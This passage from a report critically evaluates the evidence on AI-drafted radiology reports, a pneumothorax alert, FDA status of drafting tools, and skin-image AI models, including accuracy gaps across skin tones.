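The researchers compared 11,980 examinations that radiologists had reported using a draft with 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported shortly before they first used one. Both sets had the same mix of chest and other X-rays, and neither included reports that a trainee had helped to write. Mean documentation time was 189.2 seconds without drafts and 159.8 seconds with them, a saving of 29.4 seconds, or 15.5%. The margin of error was 21.5 seconds, so the true saving could be anywhere from about 8 to 51 seconds.

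The paper gives inconsistent totals for the time saved. Its figure of roughly 12 radiologist shifts fits 29.4 seconds for each of the 11,980 examinations, or about 98 hours. But it also reports a total of just over 63 hours, which would be only 19 seconds per examination.

Radiologists changed the drafts a good deal. The researchers counted the words that radiologists replaced, added or deleted and divided the total by the length of the draft. The median was 0.31 for chest X-rays and 0.63 for other parts of the body, so a typical 100-word draft on a knee or a wrist needed about 63 changes. Even so, the researchers found no sign that drafts saved less time on these X-rays than on chest X-rays. They could have missed a difference, since only 18% of the examinations were of other parts of the body, but the result fits the Chinese trial, in which even weak drafts saved time.

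To check whether the faster reports were also worse, the researchers first counted addenda, the notes radiologists add to signed reports to correct errors. They found 16 without drafts and 17 with them. With counts this small, the true number with drafts could be anywhere from half to twice the number without them. Radiologists also write addenda only for errors that somebody noticed.

The second check was a peer review of 800 reports, half of them written with drafts. The reviewers did not know who had written each report or whether the writer had used a draft. They rated accuracy from 1 (disagreement with most of the report) to 4 (all findings reported appropriately) and wording from 1 to 3. Neither accuracy (*p* = 0.41) nor wording (*p* = 0.06) differed significantly between the two groups.

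Huang and colleagues conclude that drafts maintained clinical quality. The review makes a large drop in quality unlikely, but it was too small to rule out a modest rise in serious errors. If these occurred in 3% of reports without drafts and 5% with them, a simple comparison of 400 reports of each kind would find a statistically significant difference only about three times in ten. The study was also not an independent test of the model, because eight of the 14 researchers, including the two who take responsibility for the accuracy of the analysis, reported patents at various stages of application.

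### An alert for collapsed lungs

The draft is ready before a radiologist opens the X-ray, so software can search it for emergencies. Northwestern tested this for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. An ordinary classifier may flag every case, including those that doctors are already draining. A draft can also mention the size of the collapse or a chest tube, so the software can leave out cases that need no urgent call. Northwestern's system aimed to flag only unexpected collapses that needed action and excluded, for example, patients who had recently had chest surgery.

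The alert ran from February 5 to April 24, 2024, without clinicians seeing its output. It screened 97,651 examinations and flagged 78, or about one a day. The researchers then searched the radiologists' final reports for cases the alert should have flagged. They found 33 examinations with a pneumothorax that met the system's criteria and had led the radiologist to notify the patient's doctors.

| | Pneumothorax the alert should flag | All other examinations | Total |
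|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 24 | 54 | 78 |
| Not flagged | 9 | 97,564 | 97,573 |
| Total | 33 | 97,618 | 97,651 |

The sensitivity is 24 ÷ 33, or 72.7%, and the specificity is 97,564 ÷ 97,618, or 99.9%. The positive predictive value is 24 ÷ 78, or 31%. More than two thirds of the alerts were false by this definition, because only about one in 3,000 examinations showed the kind of collapse the system was meant to detect.

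Many of these false alerts would still have been useful, however, and the predictive value depends on what counts as a correct alert.

| Definition of a correct alert | Alerts | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| The final report described a pneumothorax | 56 of 78 | 72% |
| The radiologist called the patient's doctors | 30 of 78 | 38% |
| The radiologist called and the case met the system's criteria | 24 of 78 | 31% |

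Six cases led to a call but did not meet the criteria on later review, because information about the patient's location or earlier scans had reached the health record late. Even under the strictest definition, 54 false alerts in 80 days would be a small burden for 12 hospitals.

The sensitivity is less certain because there were only 33 cases, which gives a 95% interval of about 56% to 85%. The final report was the reference, so a pneumothorax that both the model and the radiologist missed would also count as a correct negative. In the nine cases that the alert missed, the model's draft stated that there was no significant pneumothorax. The radiologists described all but one of these nine as small, suspected or uncertain. A radiologist editing one of those drafts would have had to notice the pneumothorax without an alert.

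The main argument for such an alert is speed. It was ready a median of 24 seconds after the examination, while radiologists notified the patient's doctors after a median of 24.5 minutes. For a few patients the delay was much longer. One went home from the emergency department after a preliminary reading missed a large pneumothorax, and the hospital called the patient back six hours later, after a senior radiologist had checked the X-ray. Another was in hospital for suspected pneumonia, and the treating team noticed the collapsed lung only after a sudden drop in oxygen 11 hours after the X-ray. An alert might have helped both patients, but the alerts ran silently in this study, so it could not measure whether doctors would have acted on them in time.

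### What random assignment would settle

Northwestern's radiologists chose when to use a draft. If they used drafts more often for easy X-rays, they would have finished those reports faster even if the drafts saved no time.

Suppose a radiologist takes 120 seconds to report an easy X-ray and 240 seconds to report a hard one, with or without a draft. If half the X-rays are easy, the average before the tool is introduced is 180 seconds. If the radiologist then uses drafts mainly for easy X-rays, so that these make up 70% of the reports with drafts, those reports average 156 seconds. Comparing the two averages would show a 13% saving, nearly as large as Northwestern's, even though the tool had no effect on speed.

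Huang and colleagues ran several checks that make such explanations less likely. They found no significant difference in the body parts that the two sets of X-rays covered, and drafts were associated with shorter times across a wide range of abnormalities. Leaving out one radiologist at a time hardly changed the result, so no single radiologist accounted for it. A control group of radiologists from the same departments, who did not use the model, showed no noticeable change in speed between 10,897 examinations before its introduction and the same number after. This makes a general change, such as a quieter season or faster computers, an unlikely cause.

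The control group does not rule out selective use, however, because its members had no drafts to use selectively. The radiologists who used the tool may also have differed from those who did not, such as in how much they disliked dictating. The Chinese trial avoided these problems by assigning radiologists at random, and its saving was similar, at 18%. This makes it more likely that most of Northwestern's saving was real, although the Chinese radiologists were all juniors and used a different model.

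A hospital that already generates a draft for every X-ray could test at little cost how drafts affect reporting time. It would hide the draft for a random half of the examinations and have the same radiologists report both halves, which would contain about the same mix of easy and hard cases. With enough examinations, the hospital could also compare errors.

Faster documentation does not guarantee shorter waits for patients. Radiologists might use the time they save to report more scans, or to talk to colleagues and take breaks. Huang and colleagues say researchers still need to find out whether saving time on single reports raises productivity or reduces burnout, and whether the model's performance drifts over time.

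### CT at Northwestern

Northwestern later introduced drafts for CT. *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time* (Carey, 2025) previewed the results before a presentation at a radiology conference in December 2025. The study covered 52,230 examinations, of which 41% were of the brain, 35% of the abdomen and pelvis, and 21% of the chest. It compared examinations with drafts, performed between January 5 and April 15, 2025, with a random sample that the same radiologists had reported shortly before.

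CT reports written with drafts took 5.7 minutes less, a reduction of nearly a quarter, which implies that reports without drafts took about 23 or 24 minutes. The time saved per report was more than 11 times that for X-rays. A CT scan has more to describe, so a draft can supply more text. The rate of addenda did not differ, but it is a weak measure of safety for the same reason as with X-rays.

Radiologists again chose whether to use the draft, which could distort this comparison even more. A follow-up scan of a patient whose condition is stable can take far less time than a scan after a car crash, so a small shift towards simple scans would have a large effect on the average time. The earlier scans were sampled at random, so they represent the radiologists' usual work, which may differ from the scans for which they later chose drafts.

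### Aidoc's First Read and other company results

The newest large study reports fewer errors with drafts. On November 30, 2026, the medical AI company Aidoc announced preliminary results for First Read, its system for drafting reports from images. According to Imaging Technology News, specialist radiologists reviewed more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases using a scale adapted from RADPEER, without knowing which reports radiologists had written with First Read.

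| | Reviewer agreed, without drafts | Reviewer agreed, with drafts | Clinically significant discrepancy, without drafts | Clinically significant discrepancy, with drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 94.5% | 97.0% | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| Chest X-ray | 93.9% | 96.2% | 4.8% | 3.3% |

Aidoc describes these differences as reductions of 45% for CT and 31% for chest X-rays. In absolute terms, CT reports had 20 fewer significant discrepancies per 1,000, and X-ray reports had 15 fewer. If drafts caused the whole difference, using them for about 50 CT scans would prevent one significant discrepancy.

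Chance is unlikely to explain the results if the groups were of roughly equal size. With 5,000 reports in each, the 95% interval for the CT difference would run from about 1.3 to 2.7 percentage points. The more serious uncertainty is whether the reports written with First Read were chosen at random or by radiologists, hospitals or the software. Blinding the reviewers prevents them from favouring one group, but the groups could still differ. If more accurate radiologists were more willing to try the system, or if it was available mainly for simpler scans, its reports would contain fewer errors even if the drafts didn't help. Differences between readers can be large, as the AIRead experiment showed.

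The study also comes from the vendor, Aidoc, which released it while seeking a market for the product. The results therefore justify a randomised trial, but they are not yet good evidence that drafts prevent errors.

Aidoc's figures are compatible with Northwestern's finding of no difference in accuracy, because the models and hospitals were different and Northwestern's review of 800 reports would probably have missed a difference of this size. The figures also suggest that most errors never lead to an addendum. Reviewers found a significant discrepancy in 4.8% of the chest X-ray reports written without First Read, while radiologists at Northwestern added a correction to only 0.13% of their X-ray reports. Reviewers can be wrong and the two groups of patients differed, but this probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

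Harrison.ai, the company behind Harrison.Rad 1.5, reports that its drafting software cut reporting time by 49% in a pilot reader study, with a 95% interval of 43% to 54% (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). That is three times the saving on X-rays at Northwestern, perhaps partly because mistakes in the study could not harm patients.

Harrison.ai also compared its drafts with radiologists' unaided readings for 14 important findings. On average, the drafts mentioned 63% of the abnormalities that the radiologists had missed. How much this helps in practice depends on whether radiologists accept the additional findings when they are right, and on how many false findings come with them.

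### A review of 101 studies

Few studies of generated reports resemble Northwestern's. In a review in the Journal of Medical Internet Research, a separate team, Huang and colleagues of the National Cancer Center in Beijing, examined 101 peer-reviewed studies published up to May 2026. Only five were prospective or took place in real clinical work. Another 28 compared readers or ways of working without random assignment, and 68 were retrospective or technical tests. The model wrote the report alone in two thirds of the studies, and only 15 studies examined drafts that a clinician worked on with the AI.

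The reviewers judged the risk of bias, meaning the risk that a study's design or conduct distorted its result. They rated it moderate in 15 studies, high in 72, serious in 14 and low in none. They had high or serious concern about confounding in 30 of the 33 studies of readers and clinical work. Confounding occurs when the groups differ in something other than the use of AI, as with the easy and hard X-rays in the example above.

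The handling of failed reports raised high or serious concern in all 68 technical studies. Suppose a model produces no usable text for 100 of 1,000 X-rays, and raters accept 720 of the other 900 reports. A paper that leaves out the failures would give an acceptance rate of 80%, but a hospital would get an acceptable report for only 72% of its X-rays.

The review rates the certainty of the evidence as very low for all four outcomes it considered: acceptance by experts, blinded preference, safety and workload. Very low is the lowest of four levels on the GRADE scale, which medical reviewers use to rate how much they trust a body of evidence. It means the true effect could be very different from what the studies found, in either direction. The reviewers also could not average the results, because no outcome had two studies with comparable methods and usable data.

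AI assistance reduced radiologists' work in one study and increased it in another. In the first, it cut reading time for brain MRI from 61 to 53 seconds. In the second, radiologists needed 18.3 seconds to edit an impression that a model had drafted, compared with 12.2 seconds in the ordinary process, and they changed 12.3 words instead of 5.7. This model wrote the impression from existing findings, so the result is weak evidence about drafts written from images, but it shows that a draft can create more work than it saves.

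The review also includes false-finding rates from the comparison by Hong and colleagues: 11.3% of ratings of the model's reports and 9.7% of ratings of the radiologists' reports. The count in the review's table, 971 of 8,580 ratings, matches the 11.3%. The review's text gives 1,527 of 8,580, which would be 17.8%. This is probably a mistake, because 1,527 is the number of ratings in which the radiologists had missed a finding.

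The reviewers may have rated the studies' risk of bias too uniformly. They assessed the technical studies with their own checklist and did not measure agreement between two assessors. They excluded preprints, and their table of 21 studies with clinically interpretable results omits Northwestern's X-ray study, although that study measured time, accuracy and addenda in routine care. Including it would not change the overall picture much, because it also lacks random assignment.

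### Breakthrough designation and clearance

In the United States, a company generally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can market software that interprets medical images. In 2026, both Aidoc and Harrison.ai announced that the FDA had granted their drafting tools a breakthrough device designation, which does not by itself allow the companies to sell the tools.

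A company can obtain the FDA's breakthrough designation while it is still developing a device. According to Aidoc (2026), the FDA grants it to technologies that significantly advance the diagnosis of severe diseases and address an unmet need. Iversen (2026), reporting on the designation of Aidoc's AI tool for drafting radiology reports, writes that it may speed up a company's dealings with the FDA during development and review. The company still has to show that the device is safe and effective enough to market.

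Clearance is the FDA's decision to allow a company to market a device. Most imaging software goes through a process called 510(k), in which the company must show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. The FDA clears a product for a stated use, and the company needs a new decision to market the same underlying model for a substantially different use.

The table shows the position of four products at the beginning of December 2026, according to the companies' announcements.

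| Product | Function | Position in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Aidoc First Read | Drafts reports from images | Designated in June 2026, not cleared |
| Harrison.ai draft reporting | Drafts reports from images, earlier scans and clinical history | Designated in November 2026, not cleared |
| Aidoc CT triage | Flags urgent scans of the body | Designated in August 2025, cleared by January 2026 |
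| DeepHealth Chest XRay | Detects and locates abnormalities | Cleared in September 2026 |

Aidoc describes First Read as a broad tool for chest X-rays, but the FDA granted its designation for only four life-threatening findings. The designation does not cover CT, where the November study found the largest difference. First Read uses the same architecture as Aidoc's CT triage software, which has clearance, but that clearance does not cover writing reports.

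The process can be quick. The triage software received its designation on August 7, 2025, and the company announced its clearance the following January (Imaging Technology News, 2026). But *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* states that only 16% of designated devices have received marketing authorisation, although two of the company's four have. The 16% includes devices designated too recently for a decision, so it does not predict the success rate of today's applicants.

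DeepHealth's chest X-ray software has a narrow permitted use, although it is built on a foundation model, a large model that learns general patterns from many X-rays and can serve as the basis for several products. According to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026), the software detects and locates four categories of abnormality: nodules, consolidation, abnormalities in the middle of the chest and around the roots of the lungs, and abnormalities of the space around the lungs, such as pneumothorax. The clearance is for detection, so a radiologist still writes the report.

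A product of this kind is much easier to test than one that writes free text. A company can measure sensitivity and specificity for each of four categories, but a generated report might mention hundreds of conditions, compare them with earlier scans and recommend treatment. Testing for rare conditions alone would require enormous studies. This may be why Aidoc's designation names four findings.

Other drafting tools are already on sale. Imaging Technology News' *HOPPR Launches Presto to Help Simplify Draft Reporting in Radiology Workflows* (2026) describes Presto, which became available in June 2026. It takes findings from whichever image-reading AI models a radiology practice has chosen and inserts them into the radiologist's own template. Those models interpret the images, so Presto's drafts can contain only what they detect. A hospital therefore needs to know which part of a product interprets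 the image and what the regulator has allowed that part to do.

The two leading American applications for drafting reports from images were still investigational in December 2026. The companies' statements do not show whether the FDA has cleared a similar tool from another developer. In Europe, medical devices need a CE mark, which shows that they meet the European Union's requirements. DeepHealth's European version has one and analyses more than 2.8 million examinations a year, but this does not show that a report-writing tool has one too. A hospital can check a particular product in the FDA's public database or on its European certificate. The stated intended use matters more than the product's name or the model it uses.

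Northwestern instead built a model for its own hospitals and studied it with an ethics board's approval. The board waived the requirement for patients' consent because it considered the risk from collecting the data minimal. A hospital buying a drafting tool could not use that approval as evidence that the tool was ready for its patients.

### Who answers for a signed report

The radiologist who signs a report is professionally responsible for all of it, including the sentences a model wrote. Harrison.ai says the radiologist reviews, edits and approves every report, and Aidoc says clinicians keep oversight and final approval. Aidoc also acknowledges that every sentence in a report matters clinically and legally, and lists errors, inconsistencies and automation bias among the known risks.

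These statements describe how the companies want doctors to use the software, but they do not determine who would have to compensate a patient who was harmed. The patient might bring a claim against the radiologist, the hospital or the manufacturer, and the outcome would depend on the country's law and on what each of them did. For example, a manufacturer might be liable for a defect in its software, and a hospital for giving its radiologists too little time to check the drafts.

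Huang and colleagues compare editing an AI draft to the established practice of a senior radiologist correcting a trainee's report. The comparison is fair in terms of responsibility, because the senior radiologist answers for the final text in both cases. But a trainee can explain why a shadow looked harmless, and a senior radiologist who has worked with a trainee for months knows which mistakes to expect. A model's errors may be less familiar, and an update can suddenly change them.

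The radiologist is also responsible for anything the draft leaves out. One who signs "No pneumothorax" is responsible for that statement even if they never looked for one, so they have to examine the image as thoroughly as they would without a draft. Drafts can safely reduce the time spent dictating and typing, but not the time spent examining the image. Northwestern's figures for documentation time do not show how much of the saving came from less dictating and typing and how much from less time examining images.

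Northwestern's system stores every draft and final report, and records whether the radiologist used the draft and the time taken. If a report contained a false finding, the hospital could use these records to see whether it came from the model or the radiologist.

Such records could also reveal failures that are no radiologist's fault. A draft that mentions a large collapsed lung may be in the hospital's system within seconds, hours before anyone reads it. If the patient goes home in the meantime, the hospital will have to explain why it had no procedure for acting on the warning.

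## Skin images and dermatology

Unlike a draft radiology report, an assessment of a skin photograph may go straight to the patient.

### What a skin photograph shows and leaves out

Most skin pictures are ordinary photographs. *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that hospital doctors who want a dermatologist's opinion usually send camera or phone pictures, with widely varying lighting and framing. Skin specialists also use dermoscopy, which magnifies a spot under controlled light. Luc Thomas, a dermatologist in Lyon, says in HMP Global Learning Network's *Experienced Dermatologists Continue to Outperform Artificial Intelligence in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* that dermoscopy helps doctors decide which spots to cut out. The two kinds of image look very different, so a model's good result on one is weak evidence that it will do well on the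 other.

Bhagwat, Wittles and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effect of Fitzpatrick Skin Type Prompting on Diagnostic Accuracy* that a model with one photograph lacks the other information a dermatologist can gather in the clinic. The dermatologist can feel whether a lump is hard, look at the rest of the skin, and ask how a spot has changed and what medicines the patient takes.

The strongest reference standard is a biopsy, in which a doctor removes tissue and a pathologist examines it under a microscope. But doctors mostly biopsy spots that worry them, so test sets with biopsy results contain few of the plainly harmless spots that people photograph. Dermatologists usually diagnose rashes such as eczema without a biopsy, so tests on rashes rely on their opinions.

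### 652 physicians and an image model

In June 2026, Julien Anriot, Thomas and colleagues published a large comparison of doctors and AI in *JAMA Dermatology*. Thomas considered earlier contests unfair to doctors because they did not resemble a real consultation. His team used 1,117 cases from a dermoscopy test for students and doctors, which includes rare tumours and harmless spots easily mistaken for cancer. Each case had the patient's details, at least one ordinary photograph and a dermoscopic image. Readers chose one of nine categories, such as melanoma, mole or basal cell carcinoma (a common skin cancer).

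According to the abstract in the Institut national du cancer's *Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings*, 652 physicians completed 1,092 sittings of 100 cases between March 2023 and August 2025. The table combines the abstract's results with those in The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*.

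| Reader | Correct category |
|---|---|
| Physicians with more than 10 years of dermoscopy experience | 74.2% |
| PanDerm, dermoscopic image only | 72.2% |
| PanDerm, with photographs and patient details | 66.3% |
| All physicians | 65.9% |
| Physicians with less than 1 year of experience | 59.1% |
| Older image classifier | 56.7% |

The image-only version of PanDerm outperformed physicians with less than three years of experience and matched those with three to ten years. The most experienced group outperformed it by two cases in every 100.

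PanDerm did worse when it received more information. In *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis*, McNulty (2026) quotes the researchers as saying this was probably because the model had trained on close-up photographs, while the test photographs were taken from further away. They also noticed that many of the cancers both versions missed were on the hands and feet, perhaps because public training sets contain few melanomas on those areas.

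When the only question was whether a lesion was malignant, PanDerm's balanced accuracy was 0.82, compared with 0.65 for the physicians. Its specificity was 94%, which implies a sensitivity of about 70% (2 × 0.82 − 0.94), so it classified roughly three in ten cancers as benign. The physicians' specificity was 65%, which by the same calculation implies a sensitivity of about 65%. However, Dermatology Times' *Real-World Study Finds Experienced Dermatologists Outperform AI in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) reports that physicians had higher sensitivity than the AI, which is hard to reconcile with these estimates. In both reports, the most experienced doctors found the largest share of cancers.

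Most of the readers were French, and most patients were of European origin. Four of the study's 11 authors had also helped develop PanDerm.

PanDerm is an image model with no language model, so it cannot explain its classifications or answer questions. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, trained it on more than two million skin images from 11 institutions. In Anriot's test, it classified skin lesions from dermoscopic images almost as well as an expert. This result does not show that a chatbot could do the same, or that either would succeed with a phone photograph, which the better version of PanDerm never received. A developer could build an encoder like PanDerm into a vision-language model, but in Maye-Lasserre's CT experiments better encoders did not produce better reports.

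### Matching images with the names of diseases

DermFM-Zero, from some of the same researchers, connects images with language but does not write text. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) first trained its vision encoder on three million unlabeled images by hiding half of each image and having the encoder predict features of the hidden part. They then used contrastive training on about a million image-text pairs.

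To make a diagnosis, the software inserts the name of each candidate disease into several phrases, such as "a photo of psoriasis", and averages their vectors. It then chooses the disease whose average vector is most similar to that of the image:

$$\text{diagnosis} = \underset{c}{\arg\max}\ \cos(\mathbf{v}, \bar{\mathbf{u}}_c)$$

Here **v** is the image's vector and **ū**<sub>c</sub> is the average vector for disease *c*. A clinic can add a disease to the list by typing its name, without retraining the model, but the model can't suggest a disease that is not on the list.

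"Zero-shot" in the paper's title means that the developers did no further training for each test. The model's original training data still covered many of the diseases. More than half of the image-text pairs came from MoleMap, a chain of skin clinics in Australia and New Zealand, and these pairs had labels for 65 classes of skin disease.

Accuracy depended heavily on the number of candidate diagnoses. Balanced accuracy (the average sensitivity across the diseases) was 74% with seven types of lesion and 45% with 134 conditions. It was 89% on a test of "rare diseases", but that test had only five categories, and two of them, acne and vitiligo, are common.

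Skin images also contain distractions such as rulers, hair and pen marks, which a model may wrongly associate with a disease. Yan and colleagues identified the internal features that responded most strongly to each distraction and switched those features off. The model's ability to separate the diagnoses in the affected images, measured by the area under the ROC curve, improved by 12% to 38%.

In two reader studies, doctors diagnosed each case alone, then saw the model's three most likely diagnoses and could change their answers.

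| Readers and cases | Measure | Alone | With DermFM-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 general practitioners, 98 skin conditions | Correct diagnosis among their top three | 26.6% | 48.2% |
| | Appropriate treatment decision | 50.4% | 59.2% |
| | Potentially harmful decision | 40.0% | 34.1% |
| 34 clinicians, suspected skin cancers | Correct diagnosis | 50% | 61% |
| | Appropriateness of treatment decision | 70% | 73% |

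The general practitioners' diagnoses improved far more than their decisions, and about a third of the decisions were still potentially harmful. No one reconsidered the cases without the model, so some of the gain may come from the second look, though that alone is unlikely to explain the whole rise from 27% to 48%. In the cancer study, non-experts with the model diagnosed 59% of cases correctly, compared with 55% for experts working alone, but the non-experts' treatment decisions were no better than the experts'.

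A third study compared the model with doctors on Anriot's 1,117 cases. The model scored 71.7%, against an average of 69.4% for dermatologists, but it trailed readers with three to ten years of experience by 1.4 points and those with more experience by 1.9 points. The study probably doesn't independently confirm Anriot's result, because it reports 1,090 clinicians, close to Anriot's 1,092 sittings, and the older classifier's score also works out to 56.7%. If the readers are the same, the 1,090 may be sittings rather than people.

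One of the senior authors owns shares in MoleMap, and at least two authors work for the chip maker NVIDIA.

### A model that writes out its reasoning

SkinGPT-R1 is a vision-language model that describes the image, compares possible diagnoses and gives a conclusion. Shen, Qian and colleagues (*SkinGPT-R1*, 2025) built it on Vision-R1, a general-purpose reasoning model with seven billion parameters.

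The SkinGPT-R1 team had no large collection of dermatologists' written reasoning to train on, so it used AI models to generate reasoning texts. One model described each image without naming a disease. A second received the description and the correct diagnosis, and wrote an argument leading to that diagnosis. A third put the text into a standard form. Another model, which the team had trained to imitate dermatologists' ratings, scored 15,000 of these texts, and the 10,000 with the highest scores became the training set. SkinGPT-R1 learned from arguments written with the diagnosis already supplied, whereas a doctor reasons about a new patient without it.

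For the test, dermatologists checked and corrected 3,000 reference texts. A single AI evaluator then compared each model's reasoning with the reference and the image, and gave the reasoning six scores, each from 1 to 5.

| Mark | SkinGPT-R1 | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 3.48 | 3.13 | 3.14 |
| Safety | 4.19 | 4.09 | 4.09 |
| Medical grounding | 3.46 | 3.52 | 3.44 |
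| Coverage | 4.40 | 3.99 | 3.97 |
| Coherence | 4.03 | 4.02 | 3.99 |
| Precision of description | 4.64 | 4.48 | 4.34 |
| Average | 4.03 | 3.87 | 3.83 |

The reference texts came from the same process as SkinGPT-R1's training texts, which probably favoured that model because it had learned their structure and style. All three models got higher marks for description than for accuracy.

SkinGPT-R1 picked the correct diagnosis from a list for 32.9%, 37.6% and 8.6% of images in three public collections. The last collection has 39 categories, so random guessing would be right about 3% of the time. Shen and colleagues did not report these results for GPT-4o-mini or Gemini. A reader who saw only the average score of 4.03 out of 5 could easily overestimate how often the diagnosis was correct.

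### Tests of general-purpose chatbots

*Large language models for dermatological image interpretation* (Cirkel, Lechner and colleagues, 2025) tested seven general-purpose models in December 2024 on 500 photographs of four skin diseases. GPT-4o did best, with 67.8% correct. The photographs came from public websites, so the models may have trained on some of them. The researchers also chose diseases that are often recognisable by sight.

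Chatbots did much worse on nails. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Pitfalls of Publicly Available Artificial Intelligence Models* (Boghosian, Joulfayan and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4o and a version of Gemini on 110 photographs of 11 nail conditions. All three models were old by the time the study was published in March 2026. GPT-3.5 was a text-only model, so it is unclear what processed the images in that part of the test. A summary from JDD, which published the study, puts the accuracy of the models' first choice at 31–34%. The right diagnosis was among their top three in 45–51% of cases. When the models were wrong, they often guessed a fungal infection, and they commonly missed warts around the nail. In a separate study, *Human expertise or artificial intelligence?*, 17 dermatologists named the right nail disease first in 70.6% of cases, though on different photographs.

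Models from 2025 also performed worse than specialists in tests. *Evaluation of multimodal large language models for psoriasis diagnosis* reports that ChatGPT-5 was the best of four chatbots at telling psoriasis from similar diseases, but all three dermatologists got every case right. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Dermatopathology* describes a study of basal cell carcinoma in which the best accuracies of ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 on 772 images ranged from about 50% to 75%.

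Bhagwat and colleagues tested two newer models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in February and March 2026 on 656 photographs with biopsy results, 171 of which showed cancer. They asked the models for the three most likely diagnoses.

| | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis first | 23.0% | 31.6% |
| Correct diagnosis in the top three | 45.4% | 53.5% |
| Cancers for which the right diagnosis was missing | 50.3% | 32.2% |
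| Sensitivity for any cancer | 67.3% | 81.3% |
| Specificity for any cancer | 42.5% | 22.9% |

When the model left out the correct diagnosis for a cancer, it may still have named a different cancer. The specificity looks especially poor because a benign spot counted as a false alarm if any of the three diagnoses was a cancer. A cautious doctor who had to name three possibilities for a dark mole would often include melanoma too. But GPT-5.2 named no cancer for about a third of the cancers, and those answers would have falsely reassured the patients.

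The newest comparison, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models for Four-Class Benchmark*, found Claude Opus 4.7 more accurate than Gemini 3 Pro at diagnosing blistering diseases of the mouth. The models also received clinical information, so the result doesn't show how accurate they are from photographs alone.

### How much the history contributes

Dermflow is a commercial system that asks questions suited to the patient's problem and combines the answers with the photographs. *Validation of a Dermatology-Focused Multimodal Image-and-Data Assistant in Diagnosis and Management* (2026) compared it with Claude Sonnet 4 on 87 images of 19 conditions in July 2025. Dermflow listed the right diagnosis for 86.2% of the images, and Claude did so for 24.1%.

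Dermflow received a patient history with each image, but Claude received only the image, so the comparison does not show which system is better at reading a photograph. The researchers also wrote each history to be typical of the correct diagnosis. In a real clinic a history can be decisive, as when HIV infection makes Kaposi sarcoma more likely than an infection that looks the same. But a history written to fit the diagnosis may reveal it, and the study did not test how often Dermflow would have been right without the image.

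The researchers argue that the achievement is asking the right questions. They could have tested this by giving Claude the answers to a standard questionnaire. When both systems received the diagnosis and the history, blinded dermatologists rated their treatment plans about equally. Two of the researchers had helped develop Dermflow, and one of them, Neil Jairath, also co-wrote Bhagwat's study of GPT-5.2 and Gemini. In an earlier study of 68 biopsied spots, *Validation of a Dermatology-Focused Multimodal Large Language Model*, Mijares, Jairath and colleagues (2025) also gave the history only to Dermflow.

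Jiang and colleagues measured the effect of history more fairly by giving the same models the same cases with and without it. They used 5,811 consultations from Yale's hospitals between 2014 and 2023, some of which had notes from the doctor who had asked for advice. The table shows how often a model's top three diagnoses included the right one.

| Model | Public photographs (DermNet) | Hospital photographs | Hospital photographs and notes |
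|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 42.3% | 24.7% | 38.9% |
| MedGemma-4B | 26.6% | 13.4% | 28.8% |

Both models did far worse on hospital photographs than on a public collection. Severe cases made up 44% of the hospital set but less than 20% of the public sets, so picture quality only partly explains the gap.

When given a note that did not suggest a diagnosis, GPT-4.1 corrected 21.5% of its wrong answers but changed 32.8% of its right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy still rose, because it had started with far more wrong answers than right ones. Notes that did suggest a diagnosis raised its accuracy further, to 46.6%.

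Jiang and colleagues also tested whether models could recognise urgent cases. GPT-4.1 identified 36% of severe cases from the photographs alone, and MedGemma identified 46%. When the models were also given notes, the best ones identified roughly 55% to 72%, which is still too low for a hospital to let them decide which patients can wait.

### Skin tone

Studies usually describe skin tone on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (very light skin that always burns) to type VI (deeply pigmented skin that never burns). The scale measures reaction to sunlight, so it is only a rough guide to colour. According to *CAMEO* (2026), tone matters for diagnosis because inflammation that looks red on light skin may look purple, brown or grey on dark skin, and most datasets of skin cancers and wounds contain mainly lighter skin.

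Measured performance gaps between skin tones vary widely. *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases in Clinical Dermatology* (2025) found that SkinGPT-4, an earlier vision-language model, performed worse on darker skin. *Skin-R1* (2025) reports accuracies between 46% and 55% across skin types for its own model. Accuracy did not decline steadily from light to dark skin, and was lowest for type II and highest for type III.

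Bhagwat and colleagues found a much larger gap for cancers. They gave each answer three points if the right diagnosis came first, two if it came second, one if it came third and none if it was missing. These are the averages for photographs of cancers.

| Skin type | Cancers | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| I–II | 49 | 1.37 | 2.10 |
| III–IV | 74 | 1.45 | 2.09 |
| V–VI | 48 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

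Gemini's lead over GPT-5.2 disappeared on the darkest skin. For harmless spots, GPT-5.2 did no worse on the darkest skin than on the lightest.

Skin colour may not be the whole cause, because the groups may also have had different cancers. Suppose a model recognises 70% of common cancers and 20% of rare ones, whatever the patient's skin tone. If rare types make up 10% of the cancers in light-skinned patients and 80% in dark-skinned ones, it will recognise 65% of cancers in the first group and 30% in the second. *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (2026) tested image encoders on the same collection of photographs and found that skin tone itself had only a small effect. Comparing the same cancer across skin tones would separate the two causes, but the darkest group had only 48 cancers, too few for that comparison. Whatever the cause, dark-skinned patients with cancer in this collection were less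 likely to get the right diagnosis.

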